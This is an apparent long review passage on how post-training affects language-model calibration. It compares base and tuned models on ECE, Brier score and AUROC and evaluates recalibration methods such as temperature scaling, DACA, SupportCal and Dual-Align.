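The earliest large measurements covered base models. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. They also used several other datasets, including MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 academic and professional subjects that most later studies also use. They labeled the options with letters and measured the probability that the model gave each letter. The largest model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely, even on TruthfulQA and on a set of logic problems that the models found hard. Calibration improved with model size, and it improved further when the prompt contained five worked examples. Across tasks, calibration had no noticeable relation to accuracy.

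Good calibration in a base model may require very little knowledge. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested Pythia, eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. On MMLU, all eight were barely more accurate than random guessing, yet their ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models' confidence was lower and varied less. The researchers suggest that larger models are more aware of what they can't do. A simpler explanation is that a model that spreads its probability evenly over four letters has 25% confidence and is right about 25% of the time, so it can be well calibrated without any awareness of its limits.

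Calibration also depended on the format of the question. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option far too rarely, even after twenty worked examples. When they asked the same model whether a proposed answer was true or false, it was well calibrated except near the ends of the probability scale, where it was overconfident. So a before-and-after comparison that also changes the prompt measures the combined effect of post-training and the new prompt. Kadavath and colleagues also tested their own RLHF models on three evaluations and found them poorly calibrated, which they attributed to the fact that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

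The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training. The pretrained model has an ECE of 0.007. After proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm developers have most often used for RLHF, the ECE is 0.074. The same post-training greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, so it did not simply make the model worse at answering questions.

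Both GPT-4 plots use the probabilities of all four letters, which makes the error look smaller than it would for chosen answers alone. Suppose a model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time. It divides the other 0.1 equally among three options, each of which is right 10% of the time. The gap is 0.20 for the chosen option and 0.067 for each of the others, so the average over all four is 0.10. This is half the chosen option's gap because the four probabilities must add up to 1, so the other three gaps together equal the chosen option's gap. If GPT-4's error followed this pattern, its ECE after PPO would be about 0.15 for chosen answers.

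### Six pairs of open models

The GPT-4 plots compare two versions of one closed model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of open-weight base and tuned models, a smaller and a larger pair from each of Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families. They also separated the effect of training from that of the chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the assistant's. Earlier studies had usually tested base models without a template and tuned models with one. In this study, each tuned model answered the MMLU questions twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own template. Tuned models often open with a word such as "Certainly" instead of an answer letter, so the researchers started the reply with "Answer:" and measured the probabilities of the four letters after it.

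| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, template | Brier score, base → tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.17 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
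| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.20 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.14 → 0.24 |
| Mean | 68.1% → 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.15 → 0.23 |

Accuracy and ECE both rose in every pair. The average ECE went from 0.062 to 0.220, and most of that rise appeared even with the plain prompt. The template added 0.027 on average, about a sixth of the rise, but its share differed between model families. It accounted for about half of the rise in the two Llama models and almost none in Qwen3 4B.

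The paper describes scoring all four options, as OpenAI did, but its numbers are consistent with scoring only the chosen answer. A model that always puts all its probability on one option and is right on 58% of the questions would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.42 if only the chosen option counts, and 0.21 if all four count. The tuned Gemma 3 4B is right on 58% of the questions and scores 0.42 on both measures, so its ECE isn't directly comparable with the 0.074 for GPT-4.

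This also helps explain why Llama 3.1 70B moved so much less than Gemma 3 4B. A model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, so an accurate model has less room to be overconfident. With the template, ECE is a little over half the error rate for both Llama models, 80% to 90% of it for the Qwen models, and close to 100% for the Gemma models. This ratio is similar for the two sizes within each family but differs a lot between families. The larger models seem to have lower ECE mostly because they make fewer mistakes, while how close a model gets to total certainty may depend on its developer's training recipe. Three families are too few to settle this, and they differ in many ways besides post-training.

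The test set was probably small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies in the paper's table match multiples of 1/285 to the precision given, which suggests 285 questions, five from each subject. With that few questions in ten bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of around 0.05. The base models' scores are therefore consistent with very little real miscalibration. The average rise is much too large to be due to chance, but the rise for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.057 to 0.109, is less certain to be real.

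The study reports no AUROC, but the Brier scores give some information about discrimination. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by always stating its overall accuracy $a$, which gives it a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. All six base models beat that score. With the template, only the two Llama models still do, and Llama 3.1 8B only narrowly (0.20 against 0.21), so their answer probabilities must still carry some information about which answers are right. The other four do no better than a constant probability would. This could mean that their probabilities no longer tend to be higher for right answers, or that they still do but on a badly stretched scale, like Model B's in the earlier example.

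### When the model rates an answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then checked whether asking the models directly would avoid the problem. They proposed each of the four options in turn and asked for confidence in that option, as P(True), as a percentage and as one of seven phrases. For the tuned models with the template, they also varied who appeared to have given the answer. In one version the option stood in the assistant's turn, as the model's own reply, and in the other it stood in the user's message. The average ECE over the six models was:

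| Way of asking | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, answer in the assistant's turn | Tuned, answer in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

All three readings were worse after tuning. The template's effect was less consistent here than for answer probabilities. It lowered the ECE of P(True) for Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen models.

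These scores cover all four options, three of which are wrong, so they aren't comparable with scores from studies that ask only about the answer a model chose. A model that replied "100%" to every option would have an ECE of 0.75. The tuned models made a milder form of this error. Their confidence in a question's four options should add up to 100%, but when the answers appeared in the assistant's turn, the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how the models were asked. A high ECE in this test largely reflects a failure to reject wrong options rather than overconfidence in a chosen answer.

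The last two columns show what the researchers call ownership bias. Models gave the same answer more confidence when it appeared as their own, by an average of 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for phrases. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect. The bias also appeared on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. The researchers explain the bias by proposing that the model trusts its own generation process and assumes it had a reason for the answer it gave. But they inserted every option into the assistant's turn, including those the model would not have chosen. They therefore varied the position of the answer in the conversation and the wording of the question ("your answer" or "the answer"), and the models may have been responding to either.

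Base models have no such markers, and Kadavath and colleagues noted that theirs had no explicit way to distinguish their own text from someone else's. A chat template provides one. Moving the answer to the user's turn removes the sign that the model wrote it and requires no further training. With phrases, this change brought the tuned models' average ECE below that of the base models. With P(True), it reversed about half of the loss in calibration. Part of the apparent damage from post-training is therefore a response to the prompt, at least when a model rates an answer already included there.

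### Pairs with nearly equal accuracy

In most of these pairs, accuracy changed along with calibration, so it is unclear whether tuning distorted the probabilities or only changed which questions the model gets wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) includes some pairs in which accuracy hardly changed. The paper compares base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, ARC-Easy (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). It takes the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer and calculates ECE from that option's normalized probability.

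| Model on MMLU | Accuracy, base → instruct | ECE, base → instruct | Entropy over options, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.43 → 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.68 → 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.61 → 0.46 |

Entropy here runs from 0, when all the probability is on one option, to 1, when the options are equally likely. Mistral's accuracy stayed within a tenth of a percentage point while its entropy halved and its ECE rose almost twentyfold. Since its ECE rose with almost no change in accuracy, an overall gain in accuracy can't be the cause of the miscalibration. ECE also rose in the other six comparisons, though for Llama on ARC-Easy it rose only from 0.080 to 0.085.

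Even with equal accuracy, the two versions of Mistral may get different questions right. For each pair of versions, the researchers selected CommonsenseQA questions on which both chose the same answer and matched the explanations for length, which left between 904 and 1,104 of 1,200 questions. They used these to compare how varied the explanations were. They could also have used them to compare calibration with the answers held fixed.

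In this study, stated confidence rose after tuning in all nine comparisons, but its ECE fell in six of them, which seems to contradict the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. The results probably differ because the models had to rate different things. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the chosen answer, and several base models stated much too little confidence in it. On ARC-Easy, for example, the Qwen base model was right 81% of the time but stated 50% confidence on average, so higher stated confidence brought it closer to its actual accuracy.

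Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, but the base model's ECE was 0.066 in one and 0.005 in the other. Prompts may explain some of the difference, and noise from a small test set could easily explain much of it. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared the same base model with versions that had received different kinds of post-training. On MMLU, the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained versions were significantly overconfident. So the direction of the change for this model doesn't depend on one developer's recipe, although the size may.

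### Which stage does the harm

Released instruct models combine the stages of post-training, so Zhu and colleagues trained their own models to separate them. They started from LLaMA-7B, an early Meta base model, and measured ECE after each of three passes (epochs) through the training data. They tested the models on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia passages, and MMLU.

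The supervised fine-tuning experiments compared two datasets of instructions and replies, Alpaca and OpenAssistant, cut to the same size. A GPT model generated Alpaca by expanding 175 examples written by people, while volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration most. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, perhaps because it had learned to follow the question format, but its ECE rose quickly in later epochs. Training only a LoRA adapter did less harm than training all the weights, and further epochs of LoRA training often raised ECE by only about 0.001.

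The researchers suspect that Alpaca did more damage because its examples are too alike. They plotted the replies in both sets by meaning and found that Alpaca's formed dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. They admit that the idea rests mostly on intuition. Two datasets can't really test it, since these two also differ in style and in who wrote them.

The effect of repeated epochs is easier to explain. Log loss favours calibration on the kind of data it is applied to, but each set has only about 11,000 replies, so a model that sees them repeatedly can lower its loss by memorizing them and pushing their probability towards 1. This training doesn't test whether the same confidence is justified on MMLU questions. Zhu and colleagues found that longer pretraining, which uses much more text and more varied text, mostly improved calibration. The LoRA result also fits this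 explanation, because a small adapter has less capacity to memorize.

The researchers then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's rankings of replies by three models, and used PPO to train the Alpaca-tuned model for three more epochs. ECE did not rise significantly. They concluded that the harm to calibration comes from instruction tuning, and that RLHF adds little to it when applied afterwards.

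That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. To save computing power, the researchers ran PPO with LoRA, which their own supervised experiments had shown to protect calibration. The supervised training that harmed calibration most had updated all the weights, so the comparison between stages is partly a comparison between full training and LoRA. PPO also started from a model that had already lost much of its calibration, which left less for PPO to damage. Finally, the preferences came from a language model, which may favor confident answers to a different degree than people do.

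Other evidence suggests that preference training contributes to miscalibration. In the Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, most of the miscalibration appeared after DPO. GPT-4's second plot is labeled "ppo", but there is no plot for the model between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of the rise in calibration error came from PPO.

The results from the two lineages conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Both lineages include supervised training with log loss, which visibly harmed calibration in one and did little harm in the other, so the objective can't be the whole explanation. The datasets, training settings and measurements also differed. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning, while Zhu and colleagues used the probabilities of single tokens. Supervised fine-tuning can probably harm calibration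 when it goes over narrow data too many times, and preference training can probably do so when it moves the policy far enough. To compare the two stages fairly, someone would have to take one base model, fine-tune it on varied and on narrow data, apply PPO and DPO to each resulting model while updating all the weights, and measure every version in the same way.

Researchers have varied only one factor, the prompt format, while holding the weights fixed. On average, it explains a small part of the rise in the ECE of answer probabilities. For the Llama models, it explains about as much of the rise as training does, so comparing a base model without the chat template to a tuned model with it will make the effect of training on ECE look about twice as large as it is.

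### GPT-4 on medical questions

One well-known result appears to go against the trend. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) gave the released, post-trained GPT-4 practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They restricted its output to the option letters and recorded the probability it gave to the letter it chose. On questions where that probability averaged 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5, at a similar probability, was right only 55% of the time. Nori and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve with scale.

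This shows that a post-trained model can be well calibrated over at least part of its range, on questions where calibration matters. It doesn't show how post-training changed calibration, because both models had already been post-trained, and they differ in training as well as size. Accuracy also affects the gap, as it did with the open models. GPT-4 answered about 85% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 between 49% and 59%, so GPT-4's gap would have been only about 0.15 even if it had been completely certain of every answer. The result is consistent with OpenAI's plots, because a model can have a gap of 0.03 among its most confident answers on one exam and a larger average error on MMLU.

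The researchers also compared the accuracy of the GPT-4 base model and the released model. The base model scored 3 to 5 percentage points higher, whereas tuning raised accuracy in all six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. But the researchers published no calibration curve for the base model, so their results don't show whether post-training left GPT-4's calibration on these questions unchanged or whether the base model was even better calibrated.

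### What the paired comparisons leave unmeasured

Comparing the AUROC of the same reading on a model before and after post-training would help decide between the output-only and internal-change views. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) scores ECE, Brier score and AUROC on twelve base and instruct pairs from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. But its main results are averages by language, which don't show whether AUROC rose or fell with tuning. The Brier scores of the two Llama models are a weak substitute, because they show that both models kept some discrimination after post-training but not how much they had before.

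The comparisons above also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. According to the theory, training with such a reward and little or no KL penalty should produce more extreme answer probabilities than moderate preference training would. Models trained this way usually reason at length before they answer, so the probability of a letter straight after "Answer:" may be a poor measure of their confidence at the end of that reasoning. A fair comparison would have to sample complete responses from the model before and after this training. The base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests were already underconfident when they reasoned.

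Closed models are harder to study because outsiders seldom have the base version. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues included one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in their test of ownership bias. Its confidence on MMLU was higher when an answer appeared in the assistant's turn, by 0.08 for P(True), 0.11 for percentages and 0.22 for phrases, so the bias is not limited to open models. Without the base model, they could not measure how much of GPT-5.2's miscalibration came from post-training. They add that developers' recipes differ and that they can't guarantee the same degree of overconfidence in other closed models. OpenAI could measure the effect of post-training on its own models by repeating the two plots it published for GPT-4, preferably with an AUROC beside each ECE and a third plot for the supervised stage.

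## What temperature scaling and other recalibration restore

If post-training only rescaled a model's confidence, a simple correction afterwards, called recalibration, should restore its calibration. Most recalibration methods adjust the model's output probabilities without changing its weights.

### Fitting a correction

To choose among $k$ options, a model computes a logit $z_i$ for each. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before converting the logits to probabilities:

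$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution, and a very large $T$ gives every option a probability close to $1/k$. Suppose there are four options, and the three the model didn't choose are equally likely. A temperature of 2.5 lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.76 and one of 0.90 to 0.55. The top option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

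Fitting $T$ usually requires questions with known answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, give the standard rule, which picks the $T$ with the lowest log loss on those questions:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_{n,y_n}(T)$$

Here $y_n$ is the right answer to question $n$. This is the loss used in pretraining, but with a single number left to adjust. Setting its derivative with respect to $1/T$ to zero gives

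$$\sum_n z_{n,y_n} = \sum_n\sum_i p_{n,i}(T)\,z_{n,i}$$

The left side is the sum of the logits of the right answers. The right side is what that sum would be, on average, if the model's probabilities were true frequencies. If the model is overconfident, the right side is too large, and raising $T$ reduces it. This makes the two sides equal over the whole dataset, but answers at a particular confidence level may still be right more or less often than that level implies.

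Platt scaling and isotonic regression work on one number per answer, such as the confidence $c$ in the chosen option, and are fitted to labels that mark each answer right or wrong. Platt scaling can take the log-odds $s = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$ and fit $\sigma(as+b)$, where $a$ stretches the scale and $b$ shifts it. Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises, and fits the step function that best matches the labels under that constraint. If answers at 0.8 are right 60% of the time and an equal number at 0.9 are right 50% of the time, it gives both groups 55%. It can fit curves that Platt scaling can't, but needs more data to do so reliably.

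Temperature scaling applied to a single confidence is Platt scaling without the shift term. It can lower a confidence of 0.8 towards 0.5 but not below 0.5, so it can't correct a model that is 80% sure of answers that are usually wrong.

### One temperature for three evaluations

The output-only view rests on a test by Kadavath and colleagues, which they call "a quick experiment" and report in one paragraph and one figure. They raised the temperature of their RLHF model to 2.5, which largely fixed its calibration on three separate evaluations. That the same temperature worked for all three suggests that RLHF had sharpened the model's probabilities by about the same factor everywhere, as in the exactly invertible case described earlier. They also point to an earlier test of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

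The figure shows calibration curves before and after the correction, but no ECE values or any measure of discrimination. The test also covers only one developer's training method. The researchers warned about more intensive reinforcement learning, so they concluded only that there is hope that good calibration can survive some forms of fine-tuning.

### When a single temperature falls short

Xiao and colleagues tested harder cases, choosing four models for their notably poor calibration. Three were trained with DPO, and the fourth was Vicuna-7B, which they describe as trained with RLHF. They left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B partly because it was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. They corrected each model with either a temperature or what they call calibration-aware fine-tuning, using 3,000 labelled questions from MMLU and two other question sets. They then measured ECE on 2,000 new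 questions from the same mixture and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that they hadn't used for the correction.

| Model | Same mixture: before → temperature → fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: before → temperature → fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 → 0.113 → 0.024 | 0.121 → 0.068 → 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 → 0.060 → 0.038 | 0.085 → 0.022 → 0.033 |
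| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 → 0.067 → 0.054 | 0.133 → 0.116 → 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 → 0.080 → 0.065 | 0.132 → 0.099 → 0.042 |

The Tulu model gives the strongest evidence against using a single temperature, but it is the exception. On the same mixture, fine-tuning gives a lower ECE than temperature scaling by 0.089 for Tulu and by only 0.012 to 0.022 for the other three models. A temperature can always bring Tulu's average confidence down to its 62% accuracy, so an ECE of 0.113 after temperature scaling means either that the model remained overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, or that the chosen temperature was not the best one for ECE. On classwise ECE, which checks the probabilities of all four answer letters separately, temperature scaling beats fine-tuning on the same mixture for all four models (0.034 against 0.058 for Tulu).

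Xiao and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to preference collapse. If 70% of raters prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, a model that matched the raters would divide its probability between the two answers in the ratio 70 to 30. After preference training the model instead tends towards

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)} \;>\; \mathbb{P}(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)$$

where the right side is the raters' actual preference rate. The calibration results are consistent with the idea that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, though they don't directly test whether pairs with more collapse lead to more overconfidence on letters.

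Their fine-tuning minimizes $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$ for the right letter $y$. They think this helps because the model learns about the subject and becomes less confident in wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that it returns the model to log loss, which favours calibrated probabilities. They found that adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference, as one would expect if log loss was already improving calibration. Accuracy on the mixture also rose by one to four percentage points, so fine-tuning changed more than the model's confidence. The fine-tuned model's good calibration is therefore weak evidence about what information the original model contained.

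In their theory, a model can regain perfect calibration without losing accuracy only if it is no more accurate than the best perfectly calibrated model. Above that threshold, in the non-calibratable regime, they give upper limits on ECE that grow as accuracy moves further above the threshold. Their example is a second kind of fine-tuning, which also trains on the text of the questions. It raised Tulu's accuracy on the mixture from 62% to 83%, but only from 78% to 80% on ARC-Challenge. To limit ECE, they repeatedly grouped the questions into bins by the model's confidence, computed the accuracy in each bin, and trained the model towards that accuracy. The final ECE was 0.090.

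The non-calibratable regime does not seem to limit corrections of the outputs. If a model is right more than a quarter of the time on four-option questions, a correction can keep its answers and always give the chosen option a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy. Accuracy stays the same, and the ECE of the chosen answers is zero. The result is as uninformative as Model A, but it satisfies the definition. So the threshold at most describes what a particular kind of training can reach, and it doesn't mark a point where information about uncertainty disappears.

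When a single temperature falls short, another option is to use a different one for each token. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict these temperatures with a small added network that reads the model's last hidden states. They trained it on a general set of instructions and replies. Training rewarded confidence in the model's top token when it matched the reply, and otherwise pushed the distribution towards giving every token the same probability. With Llama-2-7b-Chat, an RLHF model from Meta, ECE on MMLU was 0.298 before correction, 0.270 with one temperature and 0.125 with adaptive temperatures.

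Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature to the same general replies, averaging over all their tokens, and they note that tokens containing actual answers or facts are a small part of such text. The result shows that a single temperature fitted to general text transfers poorly to exam questions, but one fitted to MMLU answers might have done much better. Vector scaling, which has a separate multiplier and offset for each token in the vocabulary, transferred even worse and raised the ECE to 0.324.

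Much of the adaptive method's gain came from its training rule. With ordinary log loss in place of the push towards uniform probabilities, its ECE was 0.226. A stronger push lowered the error on MMLU further but began to hurt results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. More importantly, the added network takes hidden states as input, so it can use information that the answer probabilities no longer contain. In this respect, its success is more like that of a probe than that of temperature scaling.

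### Borrowing calibration from the base model

Labels are expensive in fields such as medicine. Since base models are usually better calibrated than their tuned descendants, a developer who has both can use the base model in place of labels. Luo, Wang and colleagues choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's on unlabelled questions:

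$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\text{base}}_{n,i}\,\log\frac{p^{\text{base}}_{n,i}}{p_{n,i}(T)}$$

On its own, matching the tuned model's confidence to the base model's makes the tuned model underconfident, because the two models often choose different answers. Suppose the base model gives 0.6 to option A and 0.2 to option B, while the tuned model picks B. Matching lowers the tuned model's confidence in B toward 0.2. But the tuned model is more accurate than the base model, and its answer is right more often than that when the two disagree. When Luo, Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat only on questions where the models disagreed, the temperature kept rising. Their method, DACA, therefore uses only the questions on which the two models agree.

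However, their theoretical argument is too strong. They state that if the base model gives the tuned model's answer a probability below $1/k$, the best temperature for that question is infinite. This is true with two options but not always with three. For example, if the tuned model's logits are 3, 2 and 0 and the base model's probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the best temperature is about 3.2.

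Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, give the correct condition. As a function of $\beta = 1/T$, the part of the divergence that varies is $-\beta\sum_i p^{\text{base}}_i z_i + \log\sum_i e^{\beta z_i}$. Its slope at $\beta = 0$, where the temperature is infinite, is $-m$, with

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\text{base}}_i z_i \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

Because the curve is convex, a finite temperature is best exactly when $m$ is positive, meaning that the base model tends to favour options that the tuned model scores above average. In the example, $m$ is 2.1 − 1.67 = 0.43. For a whole dataset, the same rule applies to the average of $m$ over the questions. Only some disagreements therefore push the temperature towards infinity, so discarding all of them wastes data.

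DACA wastes a lot of data by discarding questions on which the base and tuned models disagree. For the median pair of models tested, these made up 28.9% of MedMCQA, which uses questions from medical entrance exams, and 46.7% of MathQA, which consists of math word problems. Adding back roughly half of the disagreements gave the best calibration. SupportCal keeps them all but gives each a weight. The weight is high if the base model nearly chose the tuned model's answer and if other base models of similar size also give that answer a high probability compared with their own top answers. Average ECE fell from 0.067 with DACA to 0.051 with SupportCal across twelve models on MedMCQA, and from 0.078 to 0.057 across seven on MathQA.

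DACA, which uses no labels, cut the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086. A temperature fitted on labels did slightly worse, at 0.098, possibly because the researchers fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects and so had few samples for each. They also cut the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070, using the base version of Gemma-3-12B, a model from a different company.

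The GPT-4o result shows how little these methods take from the base model. Gemma's base model can't contain a record of what GPT-4o was unsure about before its post-training. It supplied only the temperature, a single number that set GPT-4o's overall level of confidence. All the differences in confidence between questions came from GPT-4o.

### Where the two models part ways

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* compares the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer to see how their disagreements arise. It applies each model's output weights to the hidden states at every layer, which gives a provisional probability for each answer option. When the final answers agree, the two versions stay close throughout, except that the tuned one ends up more confident. When the final answers differ, the versions stay close in the early layers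 and then diverge sharply at a middle layer.

This seems to support the output-only view where the two models' final answers agree and the internal-change view where they disagree. But sorting questions by that agreement partly builds in the result, because two models that end with the same answer are likely to have similar provisional answers shortly before. Reading early layers with the output weights may also miss information those layers hold in another form. The split at least shows that post-training can change more than the last step.

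The paper's method, Dual-Align, fits one temperature using both kinds of question. For disagreements, it mostly matches how the model's score for its chosen answer is distributed over the layers after the split, rather than the base model's probabilities. On MMLU, it lowered the tuned Llama's ECE from 0.108 to 0.029, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.015 for a temperature fitted on labels. It also lowered ECE for versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO, DPO and GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. This partly addresses the warning from Kadavath and colleagues, though the intensity of that training matters more than the algorithm.

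*BaseCal* (2026) has two versions, both of which use more than a single number from the base model. In the first, the base model's confidence in the tuned model's answers replaces the tuned model's own. This can work well even if post-training has removed all the tuned model's information about uncertainty, because the confidence comes from the base model. The second version trains a small layer to convert the tuned model's hidden states into the base model's, using pairs of hidden states from the same questions and no correctness labels. On TriviaQA, the converted states closely matched the real ones, and the method recovered the base model's calibration without running the base model again.

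This conversion supports the output-only view more strongly than successful temperature scaling does, because the confidence comes from the tuned model's own hidden states and varies from question to question. However, the new layer might just learn which kinds of question made the base model unsure, and predict the base model's confidence from the topic. Testing the layer on unfamiliar kinds of question would help distinguish this from a signal that survived post-training.

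### Can a repair prove that the uncertainty survived?

A low ECE after recalibration does not by itself show that the model's original confidences held information about which answers were correct, because a correction can also lower ECE by setting every confidence to the average accuracy, as it did for Model A.

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, provide a likely example. They asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate from 0 to 100 how much control or power the emotion in a text conveys. The model also stated the probability that its rating was right, meaning within a fixed tolerance of the human rating. They then used labelled examples to correct these probabilities.

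| Correction | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.624 | 0.527 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.351 | 0.251 |
| Platt scaling | 0.005 | 0.130 |

Platt scaling reduced ECE almost to zero, but its Brier score of 0.130 is no better than that of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy. The paper doesn't report accuracy for this task, but we can estimate it from the temperature scaling results. A Brier score of 0.251 with an ECE of 0.351 implies that nearly every confidence ended close to 0.5, so accuracy must be about 0.35 away from that, at roughly 15% or 85%. In both cases, the constant forecast would have a Brier score of 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.127. The same calculation for GPT-5-mini on four other tasks (emotional arousal, politeness, hate speech and argument quality) puts the Brier score after Platt scaling within about 0.005 of a constant forecast's.

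Wang and colleagues call this "resolution collapse" and blame the correction, but more likely the stated confidence hardly distinguished right ratings from wrong ones in the first place, and Platt scaling made this visible. They recommend temperature scaling because it preserves the order of the confidences. Platt scaling also preserves that order if its slope is positive, and its Brier score here is about half that of temperature scaling. The confidences look less collapsed after temperature scaling only because it can't move them past 0.5 to reach the true accuracy.

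The same comparison with a constant forecast gives a more encouraging result for the answer probabilities that Xie and colleagues measured on MMLU:

| Brier score on MMLU | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Llama-2-13b-Chat | Qwen-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant equal to accuracy | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.245 |
| No correction | 0.313 | 0.262 | 0.215 |
| One temperature | 0.295 | 0.235 | 0.215 |
| Adaptive temperatures | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.190 |

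Qwen's probabilities beat the constant before any correction, so they carried information about which answers were right. The larger Llama's probabilities beat it after a single temperature was applied. That temperature was fitted on general text, which can't have shown which exam questions the model gets wrong, so the information must already have been in the outputs. For the smaller Llama, only the method that uses hidden states beat the constant. A better temperature might also have brought its probabilities above the constant, or its outputs may lack information that its hidden states contain.

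The more a correction can learn from labels, the more information it can add. Temperature scaling learns a single number, which can't teach a model which questions are hard. Isotonic regression can learn a whole curve, and fine-tuning on thousands of answers can teach the model new facts. Success with one temperature is therefore better evidence about the original model than a larger success with fine-tuning. ECE can exaggerate that success. For the tuned Llama-3.1-8B in the Dual-Align tests, a temperature fitted to labels cut ECE by 86% but the Brier score by only about 4%, from 0.461 to 0.441. (That score appears to add up the errors on all the options, which would explain why it is so high.) The Brier score squares the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a gap of 0.11 made up only a small part of it. No temperature could remove most of the remaining error.

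When some questions have more than two options, a single temperature can also reorder a model's confidence across questions, as a reward can. Suppose a model gives the two options of one question probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the four options of another 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. It is more confident on the first question. At $T = 0.5$, which squares each probability and rescales, the top probabilities become 0.69 and 0.82, so the model is more confident on the second. Applying $T = 2$ to these sharpened probabilities restores the original ones. If post-training lowers AUROC by sharpening a model in this way, a temperature may restore it, so an AUROC measured only before recalibration can overstate the damage.

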